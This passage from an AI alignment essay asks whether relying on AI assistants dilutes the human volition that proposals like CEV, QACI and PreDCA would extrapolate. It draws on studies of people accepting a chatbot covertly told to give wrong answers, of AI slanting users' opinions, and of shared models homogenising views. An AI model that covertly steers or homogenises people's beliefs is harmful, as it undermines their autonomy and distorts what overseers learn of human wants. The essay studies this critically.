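One day isn't long enough to settle what humanity should do. But the AI could also work out what Noor would have written if she had been given her earlier notes, and repeat this for thousands of imagined days. She would start each morning as the same woman, with no memory of the previous days, and rely on what she had written down. Noor would be in Otto's position, although she could at least trust that every entry was hers.

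QACI uses the answers that one person, here Noor, would have given during a fixed interval in the past. The AI can't influence her, because the interval ended before the AI existed. Nobody else has to decide which of her desires are really hers, because she can think it over and answer for herself. The drawback is that the result depends entirely on Noor and whoever advises her. Mara's wishes are considered only if Noor thinks to ask what people like Mara would want.

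### Learning that came through an assistant

Suppose Mara's assistant pointed out that both of her father's falls came within a week of his starting a new blood pressure tablet, which neither she nor his doctor had noticed. Mara has learned something real, and a method of reading her volition would be perverse if it discarded that knowledge because a machine supplied it.

On facts and sound arguments, the proposals do well enough, because extrapolation will supply whatever an old snapshot lacks.

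People learn tastes and skills as well as facts and arguments. Someone whose assistant kept playing them opera may have come to love it, and a shy man may have practised difficult conversations with an assistant until he became good at them and made friends. If we took these two people as they were before they had assistants and told them more facts, they might still lack the love of opera and the friends. They would have reason to complain that an AI guided by those earlier versions was serving someone they used to be.

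*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract for a workshop on AI and moral philosophy, argues that people's values are changeable by nature, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor hold back the legitimate ones. An early snapshot keeps out illegitimate changes but also holds back legitimate ones. It leaves out both the man's friendships and a manipulated craving, since both came after the cut-off. A late snapshot includes both. No choice of date will separate good influence from bad, so anyone who reads volition from a snapshot still needs something like Christman's question about how each want arose.

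### A snapshot that gets old

In an example on Arbital, a superintelligence built by the ancient Greeks and given their opinions would have spent the rest of history arranging glorious deaths in battle. Greeks who knew more and had thought longer might have wanted something else, which is the argument for extrapolating from a snapshot of people's opinions instead of simply obeying it.

Even then, the people in the snapshot might be repelled by the result. Yudkowsky imagines someone from the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He supposes that even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and might have wondered whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led there. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and expects that any good future would contain something that horrifies people today.

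Individuals face a small version of this problem. Cardiff University's *choosing for changing selves i* considers someone deciding whether to adopt a child or move to another country. People ordinarily choose by what they value, as when they weigh staying dry against not having to carry an umbrella. But adopting a child may change what a person values, and it isn't obvious whether they should go by their present values or the ones they will have as a parent. Reading their volition from a snapshot always favours their present values.

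An AI that kept updating its picture of what people want would have the opposite problem. People inherit some of their values, such as a taste for sweet food, a sense of fairness or fondness for children, and get others from their culture. Cultural values drift, but the inherited ones have hardly changed so far. Some writers on AI alignment worry that gene editing, brain implants and very persuasive machines could soon change both. An AI that served whatever people wanted at the time would then help determine its own instructions. Even if nobody intended harm, each generation might sincerely approve of the next small change, until people wanted things that the first generation would have rejected even with full understanding.

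Several compromises are possible. The AI could average people's wants over several decades, but that only slows the drift. It could give some extra weight to the values people had just before it was built, which would stop the drift but also favor their prejudices. Or it could hold only the inherited part fixed and let culture change freely. This leaves the most room for change, but it might rule out improvements that nearly everyone would welcome, such as curing the coldness of psychopaths, if that coldness is partly inherited.

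People who favour a snapshot have a better answer, which is that it doesn't have to govern forever. In CEV, extrapolated people can replace the whole procedure, so the people of the snapshot could decide that later generations should have their own say, and on what conditions. They might accept a change of values only if people made it slowly and could still reverse it. This answer works less well for PreDCA. Once the AI is confident that it has found its precursors and knows what they want, it will defer to its users only as far as the precursors' wants require, which Kosoy counts as a weakness.

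The remaining difficulty is that people in a snapshot have only thin opinions about things they have never encountered. If you asked people today whether an adult may edit her own capacity for grief, most would have little more than a first reaction. The AI would have to extrapolate a long way from that reaction, and even then the people in the snapshot might not agree with one another.

### Children who have always had assistants

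Tomas, another invented person, is nine. An assistant taught him to read, helps with his homework and answers most of his questions, including ones he would be embarrassed to ask his parents. When Mara wonders how much of her thinking comes from her assistant, she can compare herself with who she was at forty-eight, but Tomas has no comparable earlier self.

Tomas was born after AI assistants appeared and has learned from one. A snapshot of people from before assistants would leave him out, and one from today would include everything the assistant has taught him. An imagined world without assistants might contain a boy with his name and even his genes, but that boy would have learned different words from different people and become someone else. If the AI served that boy's wants, Tomas could fairly object that nobody had asked him what he wanted.

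PreDCA treats children unevenly. Whether nine-year-old Tomas counts as a precursor would depend on accidents such as his mother's job. He might have stopped the AI by hiding her keys if she is one of the engineers, but there may be nothing he could have done if she is a baker in another country. Younger children would mostly be left out. Arbital includes small children, partly because they will have to live in the future the AI shapes.

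If Tomas had grown up without the assistant, other influences would have shaped him instead, perhaps more television or a stricter grandmother, so taking away the assistant's influence would not reveal the real Tomas. Every child's values come partly from whoever raised them. Even a child raised in a band of hunter-gatherers, the way of life humans evolved for, would learn the customs of that particular band.

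Some upbringings do harm that anyone can recognise afterwards, as when adults terrify a child, lie to him about how his body works, or teach him that certain questions are wicked. An AI could check whether Tomas's assistant did this kind of harm without imagining what he would be like if he had never had one. This test is close to Christman's list of distorting factors, and for children it seems a better guide than asking what they would be like without AI. But it would miss gentler effects. If the assistant always had an answer ready, Tomas may never have learned to spend an afternoon on a question, and nobody would call that damage in the sense that terror is.

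For now, older people can notice what children like Tomas lack. Yudkowsky extrapolates people as though they had grown up farther together, so the group would include a generation that remembers doing without assistants. If nobody builds the AI that does the extrapolating for another sixty years, hardly anyone in the group will remember life without assistants.

### Assistants as precursors

Suppose Ada's team wrote much of the AI's code with an assistant's help, and a subtle error by the assistant at a critical point would have made the project fail. The assistant could then have prevented the AI from existing. If it also counts as an agent, it meets Kosoy's definition as fully as Ada does.

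In Kosoy's PreDCA, the second step allows precursors that are animals or previously built AIs, and the third step leaves them out when the AI decides whom to serve. Excluding assistants therefore depends on sorting precursors into humans and others, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for doing that. The sorting is easy enough when the assistant runs on a company's servers and Ada is a woman in a chair. It is harder when the AI is working out what Mara wants, because many different programs could explain the same behaviour, and PreDCA picks the one that looks most like an agent.

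The AI could explain Mara's December donations as the work of Mara alone, or of Mara and her assistant acting as one agent. With made-up numbers, the pair might score 40 for how well the donations serve the goal of saving as many children as possible, and lose 15 for the length of that goal's description, leaving 25. Mara alone cares about children, her town, her father and not being taken for a fool. Her donations serve that mixture less well, and it takes longer to describe, so she might score 30 and lose 20, leaving 10. The AI would then conclude that the agent behind the donations is the pair, and that it wants what the assistant's ranking aims at. This would settle the dispute about where a mind ends with a calculation that favors simple goals, and people's goals are seldom as simple as a program's.

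Kosoy has also suggested a way for the AI to pick out its user from among its precursors. Roughly, the user is the nearest one, the agent whose observations depend most closely on what the AI does and whose actions reach the AI soonest. Someone typing at a screen would usually qualify. But suppose Mara deals with the AI through her assistant, which reads its messages first, gives her a summary and sends back a tidied version of her reply. The assistant is then nearer than she is, and again only the sorting step would keep the AI from taking the assistant for its user.

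QACI has the simplest protection against assistants, because the people who set up Noor's interval can make sure there is none in the room. If she had one, she might ask it for a first draft whatever question the AI put in place of the original, and its habits would then affect every answer in the chain. Without one, each answer is hers in a fairly ordinary sense, though she would still be influenced by whatever she had picked up from assistants before that morning. In Mara's case, that would include four years of conversations.

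## What it would mean for offloading to dilute a person's volition

Four years with an assistant have surely affected what Mara wants, but they haven't necessarily left her with less of a will of her own. Offloading *dilutes* a person's volition if it reduces the share of her wants that comes from her, whether those are the wants she expresses now or the ones she would have after extrapolation. This could happen in three different ways.

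*Thinning* leaves a person with fewer worked-out views. If Mara had compared charities herself every December, she would probably have an opinion by now about malaria and the hospice. Because she hasn't, an AI extrapolating her volition has fewer of her views to start from and could reach a wider range of conclusions.

*Substitution* replaces the view a person would have formed with the assistant's. If Mara does come to think of malaria as her cause, the AI will find that she has a definite priority, so nothing will seem to be missing.

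*Duplication* happens across a population. If the assistant nudged Mara only slightly, but nudged a million other people in the same direction, an AI that treated each person's view as independent evidence of what humanity wants would count the assistant's influence a million times.

Thinning is the easiest to notice because it shows up as spread, and Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave questions with spread pending. But in the first version of his rules, agreement among people counts for more when their wishes have stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy behind them, so someone whose opinions had thinned would have less say than a neighbour who had kept hers. Thin views can still give an AI plenty of guidance. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he certainly wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

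### When a belief counts as offloaded

To find substitution, an AI would need some way of telling a view that a person took over from an assistant from one she merely discussed with it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, propose three conditions:

- *Dependence.* The person came to believe something partly because of how the system framed it, put it together or recommended it. Looking up a phone number doesn't qualify.
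- *Commitment or action.* She goes on to endorse the belief, reason from it or act on it.
- *Sustained conformity.* Her later thinking and behaviour stay in line with what the system originally told her.

They first say that a belief counts as offloaded only if it meets all three conditions: dependence, commitment and sustained conformity. Later they allow that dependence and commitment may be enough, and that sustained conformity marks the point where the belief has become settled. They also call offloading a matter of degree, which is probably the best way to read them.

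In Guingrich and colleagues' main example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a language model where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a rather posh supermarket. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as a posh shopper, although her own beliefs might have led her to the cheaper Aldi. Suppose instead that she had asked about prices and quality, learned that Waitrose was nearer but more expensive, and picked Aldi. She would then have offloaded the search but kept the decision, which Guingrich and colleagues call *delegation*.

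By these conditions, Mara's charity list is a fairly clear case of offloading. She believes her money should go to those four charities because of the assistant's ranking, she acts on that belief, and she has never changed the order. Her father's remark about the care home isn't a case of offloading, since the assistant only stores it. Her leaning towards the home meets the dependence condition and probably the commitment condition, but six weeks is too short to tell whether it will last.

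The three conditions are less useful for deciding whether offloading has diluted a person's volition. A student who understands why the seasons change because an assistant explained it well meets all of them, and nobody would say that her belief belongs to the assistant. Dilution depends on why she goes on believing it. The reasons are hers if she could now explain the tilt of the earth to a friend. But if she believes it because the assistant said so, and would drop it if the assistant changed its answer, the belief still depends on the assistant.

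Guingrich and colleagues make two further points that matter for extrapolation, though they offer definitions and examples rather than measurements. First, a person can depend on a system while feeling that she made up her own mind, because dependence concerns what caused the belief. So Mara's feeling that she has thought it through for herself doesn't settle much. Second, beliefs are connected. Someone who takes an assistant's word on which newspapers are reliable will then pick up many beliefs from those newspapers without consulting the assistant again. An AI that searched only for beliefs the assistant had stated would miss most of the assistant's influence.

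### One model and a million people

Duplication can do a lot of damage even when nobody relies heavily on the model. A toy calculation shows how, though its numbers are invented and real people don't form opinions by taking weighted averages.

Suppose a million people each give a number in answer to the same question, such as how much of a care budget should go to help at home. Suppose also that there is an answer they would all reach if they thought for long enough. Each person's own view, h, misses that answer by a random amount, with a variance (the average squared miss) of 1. People's misses are independent of one another. They all consult one model, whose view, a, also misses with a variance of 1. Each person's verdict is

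y = (1 − λ)h + λa

where λ is how far they rely on the model. Take λ = 0.3, so that every verdict is 70% the person's and 30% the model's.

1. Averaging the verdicts gives 0.7 times the average of everyone's own views, plus 0.3 times the model's view. The model's part stays whole because it is the same for everyone.
2. The average of a million independent views has a variance of one millionth. Multiplying the views by 0.7 multiplies this by 0.49, which leaves almost nothing.
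3. The model's part has a variance of 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.09.
4. The average verdict therefore has a variance of just over 0.09.
5. An average of n independent people has a variance of 1/n, and 1/0.09 is about 11.

So the million people together are about as reliable as 11 people who had never used the model. Adding another million wouldn't help, because the variance of 0.09 doesn't shrink. If equal numbers of people used each of five independent models, the models' misses would partly cancel, the variance would fall to 0.09/5 = 0.018, and the crowd would be about as reliable as 56 people who had never used a model.

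Meanwhile, each individual has become more reliable, since a single verdict has a variance of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, compared with 1 for someone working alone. Every user therefore has a good reason to keep consulting the model, and the group is much worse off as a result. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found something similar for organisations that score people with the same algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would, because its failures are correlated.

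The size of the effect depends on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Case (λ = 0.3 unless stated) | Variance of the average | Worth this many independent people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a model | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| One model | 0.09 | 11 |
| One model, λ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| One model with a variance of only 0.01 | 0.0009 | 1,110 |
| Five independent models | 0.018 | 56 |
| Five models whose errors correlate at 0.78 | 0.074 | 13 |
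| No model, but people's own errors correlate at 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| One model, and people's own errors correlate at 0.1 | 0.139 | 7 |

The assumption that people are independent makes the biggest difference. Real people share newspapers, schools and prejudices. If their errors correlate even at 0.1, a million of them are worth only 10 independent people, and the model reduces that to 7. This is a much smaller loss than the fall from a million to 11. A very accurate model would also do much less harm, but nobody knows how to check a model's accuracy on questions about what people should want.

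The five models are also unlikely to be independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that the errors of each pair correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. The 0.78 in the table comes from this result, and a correlation that high cancels most of the benefit of having five models. It may not hold for advice about care homes, because it comes from older models predicting events, and some of the answers may have leaked into their training data. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would have expected anyway, since nearly everyone gets some hard questions wrong in the same way.

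CEV has the same problem even though it doesn't take averages, because it acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and a shared model produces agreement. Yudkowsky hoped that a population's wishes might be easier to predict than any one person's. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition. Crowds are predictable in this way when individual quirks cancel out, but an influence that everyone shares doesn't cancel. People who never use an assistant wouldn't be an unaffected sample either, because, as Guingrich and colleagues point out, they have friends and relatives who do.

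Duplication does a different kind of harm on questions with no common answer, such as which pizza toppings are best. The crowd can't be wrong about these, but people's real differences shrink, so an AI looking for agreement would find more of it than it should.

### When asking is the only way to answer

At λ = 1 a person contributes nothing to her own verdicts. Yudkowsky described something like this in 2004, when considering what people should do if they disagreed with CEV. He guessed that an AI implementing CEV would hurt people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning. He wanted them to work out their own philosophies, because otherwise they would one day ask their volitions a question and be told, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition."

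An extrapolation of a person's volition has to work with whatever ways of settling questions that person already has. Yudkowsky wanted it to continue the slow process by which people work through moral questions. Suppose Ines settles every question by asking the AI that does the extrapolating. When the AI tries to predict what she would choose to do with her savings, it finds that she would ask it, so it has to know its own answer before it can know hers. Any answer it picks will be the one she would have given, so nothing about Ines can show that it picked badly. Extrapolating a thousand more years of her thinking wouldn't help, because she would still ask the AI. If she relied on an ordinary assistant instead, there would be no circle, but the extrapolation would return the assistant's views as hers.

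In the toy formula, this matters only if Ines defers to the AI completely. Let v be the AI's conclusion about what she wants, and suppose she uses v itself as advice. Then v = (1 − λ)h + λv, where h is her own view and λ is the weight she gives the advice. As long as λ is below 1, the solution is v = h, so even if she gives her own judgement a weight of only 1%, the AI's conclusion matches her own view.

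That is reassuring only if the AI's advice is perfect. Suppose the advice differs from what the AI worked out by a small error, b. The equation becomes v = (1 − λ)h + λ(v + b), which gives v = h + bλ/(1 − λ). The gap between v and h is 0.43b at λ = 0.3, 9b at λ = 0.9, and 99b at λ = 0.99. So a small error in the advice can greatly distort v well before a person stops thinking for herself altogether.

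Hardly anyone is much like Ines, because people have ways of answering other than asking an AI. Yudkowsky described one in response to the worry that human beings are too rotten to extrapolate. When someone imagines a horrible outcome and says "Yuck", he wrote, the extrapolation runs through the part of them that says "Yuck". Mara could consult her assistant about everything and still recoil from some of its replies, and the AI could learn a great deal from that. If she stopped recoiling, she would be in real danger of becoming like Ines.

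### Supports that strengthen the will

People have always relied on outside help to do what they want, so offloading need not be a loss. Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, argue that people who seem to have strong willpower have often organised their lives so that they seldom need to resist anything. Someone who means to run every morning puts her shoes in front of the coffee maker. The architect Gerrit Rietveld built a fold-down desk, with pens and stamps, beside the entrance of the Schröder house, so that its owner could answer letters as soon as she opened them. Couples give each other a "license to nag". Heath and Anderson call this the *extended will*, by analogy with the extended mind.

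One reason to think these supports strengthen a person's will is that they serve something the person already wants. Suppose a man leaves the dishes until the food has hardened on them, and then regrets it. If he had just changed his mind about washing up, he would have nothing to regret. Heath and Anderson take the regret as a sign that, in some sense, he preferred to wash them promptly all along. Anything that gets him to the sink on time helps him act on that preference.

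It is a mistake to judge people's wills by taking their supports away. Students in their first years at college procrastinate far more than the general public, yet this predicts little about how they will work elsewhere. They have left home, lost their old routines, and no longer have parents checking on them, but their wills haven't become weaker. Anderson writes more generally in *Scaffolded autonomy* that "our autonomy requires scaffolding".

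Hall, Johansson and de Leon (2013), in *Recomposing the Will*, apply the idea to machines, suggesting that sensors and computers could help people observe their own behaviour and keep to plans they expect to be tempted to abandon. Mara's assistant could hold her to her resolution not to decide things while exhausted if she told it to refuse to discuss her father after ten at night, whatever she says at the time. Ulysses did something similar when he ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast. The arrangement would give a machine some control over her evenings but leave her more able to live by her own decisions.

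Supports can help people who didn't choose them. British pubs used to call last orders fairly early, and television stations went off the air around midnight, which got people to bed without effort. So the fact that a company designed an assistant's habits isn't a decisive objection to it. Heath and Anderson admit that this reasoning could be used to excuse paternalism. That worry is greater with an assistant than with a pub, because closing time affects when people go home, while an assistant may also advise them on what to do at home.

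### Who steers

The extended will mostly concerns carrying out decisions people have already made. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, makes the bolder claim that a language model can help someone think and leave the thinking more their own. It proposes this as a way for AI safety researchers to speed up their work, and it recommends base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. According to the essay, a base model has no goals of its own, so "the human is the only one steering", and a skilled user can direct the model almost as if it were part of her own mind.

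In an appendix, a writer called Janus describes writing with Loom, a program Janus built that shows many possible continuations of a text as branches of a tree. Janus generates a handful of continuations, or occasionally a hundred, keeps one, and branches again within a paragraph or so, typing only a few words here and there. The idea for Loom came partly from a story Janus was writing this way with GPT-3. One branch turned into the operating manual for an imaginary device for moving between possible futures, which put into words something Janus had been trying to work out.

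One commenter on the essay reports feeling "more myself with it, not less". Others are doubtful. One objects that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they become part of. Another expects that, if things go wrong, it will look less like a struggle for power and more like new goals that neither the person nor the model had before. A third thinks it is true and important that the human steers, but not unconditionally true, because some steering also happens inside the model. The essay admits that researchers might build systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because nobody has clearly defined agency.

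The amount of information a person contributes doesn't settle the question either. Picking one continuation out of a hundred gives at most 6.6 bits, about as much as the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, and the model determines everything else in the paragraph. Janus remarks on getting far more out of the system than went in. But seven answers can be enough if the questions are the right ones, and over a few hundred paragraphs they add up to a lot of direction, much as a film director shapes a film without playing any of the parts. Feeling more like oneself is pleasant, but Guingrich and colleagues have already given a reason not to rely on that feeling.

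Even if *Cyborgism* is right about base models, its argument counts against Mara's arrangement. The essay says that further training gives a model something more like goals, so everything the user gets passes through the model's preferences and biases. Mara's assistant has had that training, and she sees one reply at a time, without learning what the other ninety-nine would have been.

### Telling strengthening from dilution

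One test of whether a support serves a person's own volition is whether it prevents choices she regrets. If Mara is annoyed with herself whenever she decides something while exhausted, a support that prevents it serves a want she already had. But the test can mislead. Heath and Anderson mention a study of women who had decided before labour to do without pain relief. Most changed their minds once active labour began, and nearly all of those returned to their original view within three months of the birth. By the regret test, refusing pain relief was what they wanted all along, but Heath and Anderson say one might easily side with the woman in labour, who knew how much it hurt. The test also doesn't work for new wants, since nobody regrets failing to open a bakery she hasn't thought of yet.

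A second test is whether people who use the same assistant stay different from one another. In the toy formula, subtracting one person's verdict from another's cancels the model's part and leaves (1 − λ) times the difference between their own views, so at λ = 0.3 any disagreement shrinks by 30%. An assistant that helped people think for themselves should leave their disagreements about as large as before, or make them sharper. Suppose Mara's colleague Daniel has also spent six weeks discussing a frail parent with the assistant, and his family has always looked after its relatives itself. If Mara ends up favouring a care home and Daniel ends up with a workable plan for keeping his mother upstairs, that is some evidence that the assistant served them both. If everyone ends up favouring a care home, that is some evidence of dilution.

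It is only some evidence because the reasons may simply have been good, as they may be when different assistants agree. The comparison is more informative on questions that facts can't settle, such as how much of one's own life to give up for a parent.

A third sign is whether the person can use her new reasons in a situation she never discussed with the assistant. Heath and Anderson describe older Chinese merchants who trained on the abacus for so long that they can do large sums without one, although their fingers still move slightly. Mara can show that she has absorbed her reasons in a similar way without giving up her notes or reminders. Suppose the care home has no room until the spring. If she knows why she favoured the home, she can work out what to do for her father over the winter, and may decide that the reasons no longer apply. If she has to ask the assistant what she thinks now,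 the reasons were probably never hers.

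## What studies find about heavy users' judgments, beliefs and wants

Most researchers who study AI users have measured whether people accept an AI's wrong answers, what people can still do without it, and which opinions they state after using it. These results bear on volition only indirectly, because someone can copy a wrong answer to a puzzle and still know what she wants for her father. Most researchers have not tested whether someone like Mara can use her reasons in a situation she never discussed with the assistant, though this would be easy to do.

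### Accepting wrong answers

The most controlled evidence comes from three puzzle experiments that Shaw and Nave (2026) report in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. The experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used questions from the cognitive reflection test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

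Some participants worked alone, while others could choose whether to consult an on-screen chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave gave the chatbot hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people at a university laboratory answered seven questions each. Those working alone got 45.8% right, while those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The chatbot group opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time.

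That 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who was about to say ten cents and then reads "ten cents" hasn't given up a better answer of her own. The scores allow a fairer estimate. If people who left the chat closed did as well as people working alone, which fits the figures, then consulting the chatbot raised accuracy from about 46% to 92% when it was right and lowered it from about 46% to 19% when it was wrong. So consulting a wrong chatbot led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations.

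The same figures suggest that consulting the chatbot was fairly sensible. Access to it raised people's scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 14 when it was wrong, so it would have raised the average score if it was right more than about 36% of the time. Real assistants do much better than that on puzzles like these. As in the toy calculation about a million people and one model, each person has a good reason to consult the AI, whatever the effect on the group.

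Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with very little scrutiny, and "offloading" for directing the tool while continuing to think. When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted accepting its answer as surrender, and rejecting and correcting it as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong.

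Shaw and Nave's measure is a crude test of whether people were thinking. A participant might have worked on the puzzle, made the usual mistake, and taken the chatbot's agreement as confirmation. She would count as having surrendered, although she reached the answer herself.

People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they got more of its wrong answers. This could be a problem for extrapolation, because Yudkowsky's first rules give extra weight to settled convictions, and an AI that mistook confidence for conviction would give heavy users too much say. Confidence was still some guide to accuracy, since in the third experiment each 10-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

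People who said they trusted AI deferred to it most. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoy thinking hard, were better at resisting wrong answers. In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave compared participants who opened the chat at most once with those who opened it at least twice. The first group did about as well as people without a chatbot. Without time pressure, the second group got 80% right when the chatbot was correct and 20% when it was wrong. But participants chose how often to open the chat, so part of the gap between the groups may come from differences between the people in them. The second group also counts as heavy users only by the standards of a short experiment, since it includes people who consulted the chatbot about just two puzzles.

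The second experiment also shows why people want such help. Shaw and Nave gave half of the participants only 30 seconds per question. When they had to answer alone, these participants got 33% right, compared with 47% for those with unlimited time. Under the same time limit, frequent chatbot users got 71% right when the chatbot was correct. A usually reliable assistant is therefore worth having for someone with too little time for all their decisions.

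These experiments are limited evidence about Mara. They lasted one session, used one type of puzzle and were reported in a preprint, before peer review. University laboratories often recruit students, although Shaw and Nave found the same pattern among people they recruited online. The most important limit is that every puzzle had a correct answer, and Mara's question about malaria and the hospice may not have one.

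### What made people check

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would scrutinise the chatbot more if they had a reason to. They recruited 450 people online and offered about half of them 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also told these participants whether they were right immediately after each question.

These participants still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% for the others. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, 92% of the time against 88%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

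The same people got the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and the difference matters for volition. If the money had most of the effect, then having something at stake makes people check. Mara has a great deal at stake in her father's care, so she may already check what her assistant tells her about it far more carefully than a volunteer checks a puzzle. If the feedback had most of the effect, the result gives her little reason for hope, because nobody will tell her, right after she sends her December donations, that she put the wrong charity first.

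Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose another way to make people check an AI's answers. The assistant would show its user several models that disagree, with one playing devil's advocate, and leave the user to decide. They argue that a single tidy explanation can make things worse, because it satisfies people's wish to stop thinking. They cite work in which a language model acting as a critic improved people's critical thinking, but they didn't test their own proposal on anyone. They also used an automated classifier on 1,223 papers about how people use AI. Of those from early 2026, they estimate that about two-thirds aimed to make AI effortless to use and 13% aimed to protect people's control over their own thinking.

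Mara's assistant did half of this when it raised an objection to moving her father, but it then helped her answer it. Xu and colleagues would have had it stop after the objection. Mara's assistant also argued both sides itself, whereas they want dissent to come from models that actually differ from one another, because debates between similar models tend to end where they began.

### What people can do without the assistant

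If offloading thinking to an AI makes a person's views shallower, one might expect the abilities behind those views to weaken first. A single chatbot session can't show this, so longer studies are needed, but the existing ones are weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reviews several of them.

The most discussed study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed 19 experienced doctors at several hospitals that had introduced an AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they still did without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% a few months afterwards. If the AI caused the fall, the doctors had lost some of a skill they had spent years acquiring.

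Critics have given good reasons to doubt that the doctors got worse. The patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which also affects detection. If the doctors had got worse, other measures, such as the number of growths found per procedure, should have fallen too, but they didn't fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial of the same kind of AI had also found that it didn't improve detection, so it would be a bit odd if doctors had come to depend on it.

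Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing what remains when an assistant is taken away. They asked 54 people to write essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brain activity. In the first session, 83% of those using the language model couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written, and as a group they felt the least ownership of their work. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, add that these people still did worse when they later had to write unaided. But the 2025 study was a small preprint, and other researchers have since published a criticism of its analysis and reporting. People who can't quote their essay may also still have a view on its subject.

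Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 office workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported doing less critical thinking. Gerlich's (2025) survey found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, and the link was strongest among the youngest. Neither survey can show which came first. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat more often. Such people would produce the same pattern in a survey even if AI had no effect on anyone.

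Studies of older tools mostly find benefits. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' ability to solve problems, as one would expect if handing over the arithmetic left them more attention for the harder part. A review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although people may also stop using computers because their memory is failing.

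Generative AI may be different because it can take over composing a thought, whereas a calculator only takes over a step in it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this as a hypothesis with some early support. A possible parallel is aviation, where pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. If assistants affect people in the same way, Mara could still write a good letter to a care home, but might be slower to notice that her father's situation had changed and that she had a decision to make.

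Even a lost ability needn't be lost for good. Margondai and colleagues, who include the *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* team, argue that AI gradually takes away people's capacity to act for themselves. But they accept the long-established finding that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. They worry about the delay. A pilot who needs a skill in the next minute can't spend a week relearning it. Mara mostly could, since few decisions about charities or care homes are that urgent.

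### What people say they think

Politicians, pollsters and any AI that reads what people write have to rely on the opinions people state. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,501 British adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. Each person gave their opinions on three political proposals, drawn from 100 on subjects from healthcare to immigration. They expressed each opinion as a rating, bullet points and a paragraph. The researchers gave one of these to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote a new paragraph, then asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

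People edited only 23% of these paragraphs, and their edits were usually small. The median edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the AI's version, where 1 means identical.

People edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs even when the model had started from only a rating and had to make up the reasons. If it had started from someone's own paragraph, the lack of edits might just mean that it had expressed their view accurately. Suppose a woman strongly supports free bus travel because her brother can't drive, and the AI writes that it would cut congestion and help shops in town centres. She might well leave that unedited because it supports her side. An AI that later read the paragraph would be right that she supports free buses but wrong about why. Extrapolating her views depends heavily on her reasons, so if the buses turned out not to cut congestion, the AI might conclude that she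 would change her mind.

On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave median ratings of 65 for how important an issue was to them and 74 for how confident they were. But they had little reason to care about a paragraph written for a study, and might have taken more trouble over a letter to their member of parliament. The editing figures also measure what people were willing to put their names to, not whether they came to believe it.

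In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. A separate group of 500 judges rated the opinions in the posts, and the writers filled in a survey about their own attitudes. The assistant's slant affected the posts and shifted the writers' survey answers. The survey came straight after the writing, so the experiment can't show whether the shift lasted.

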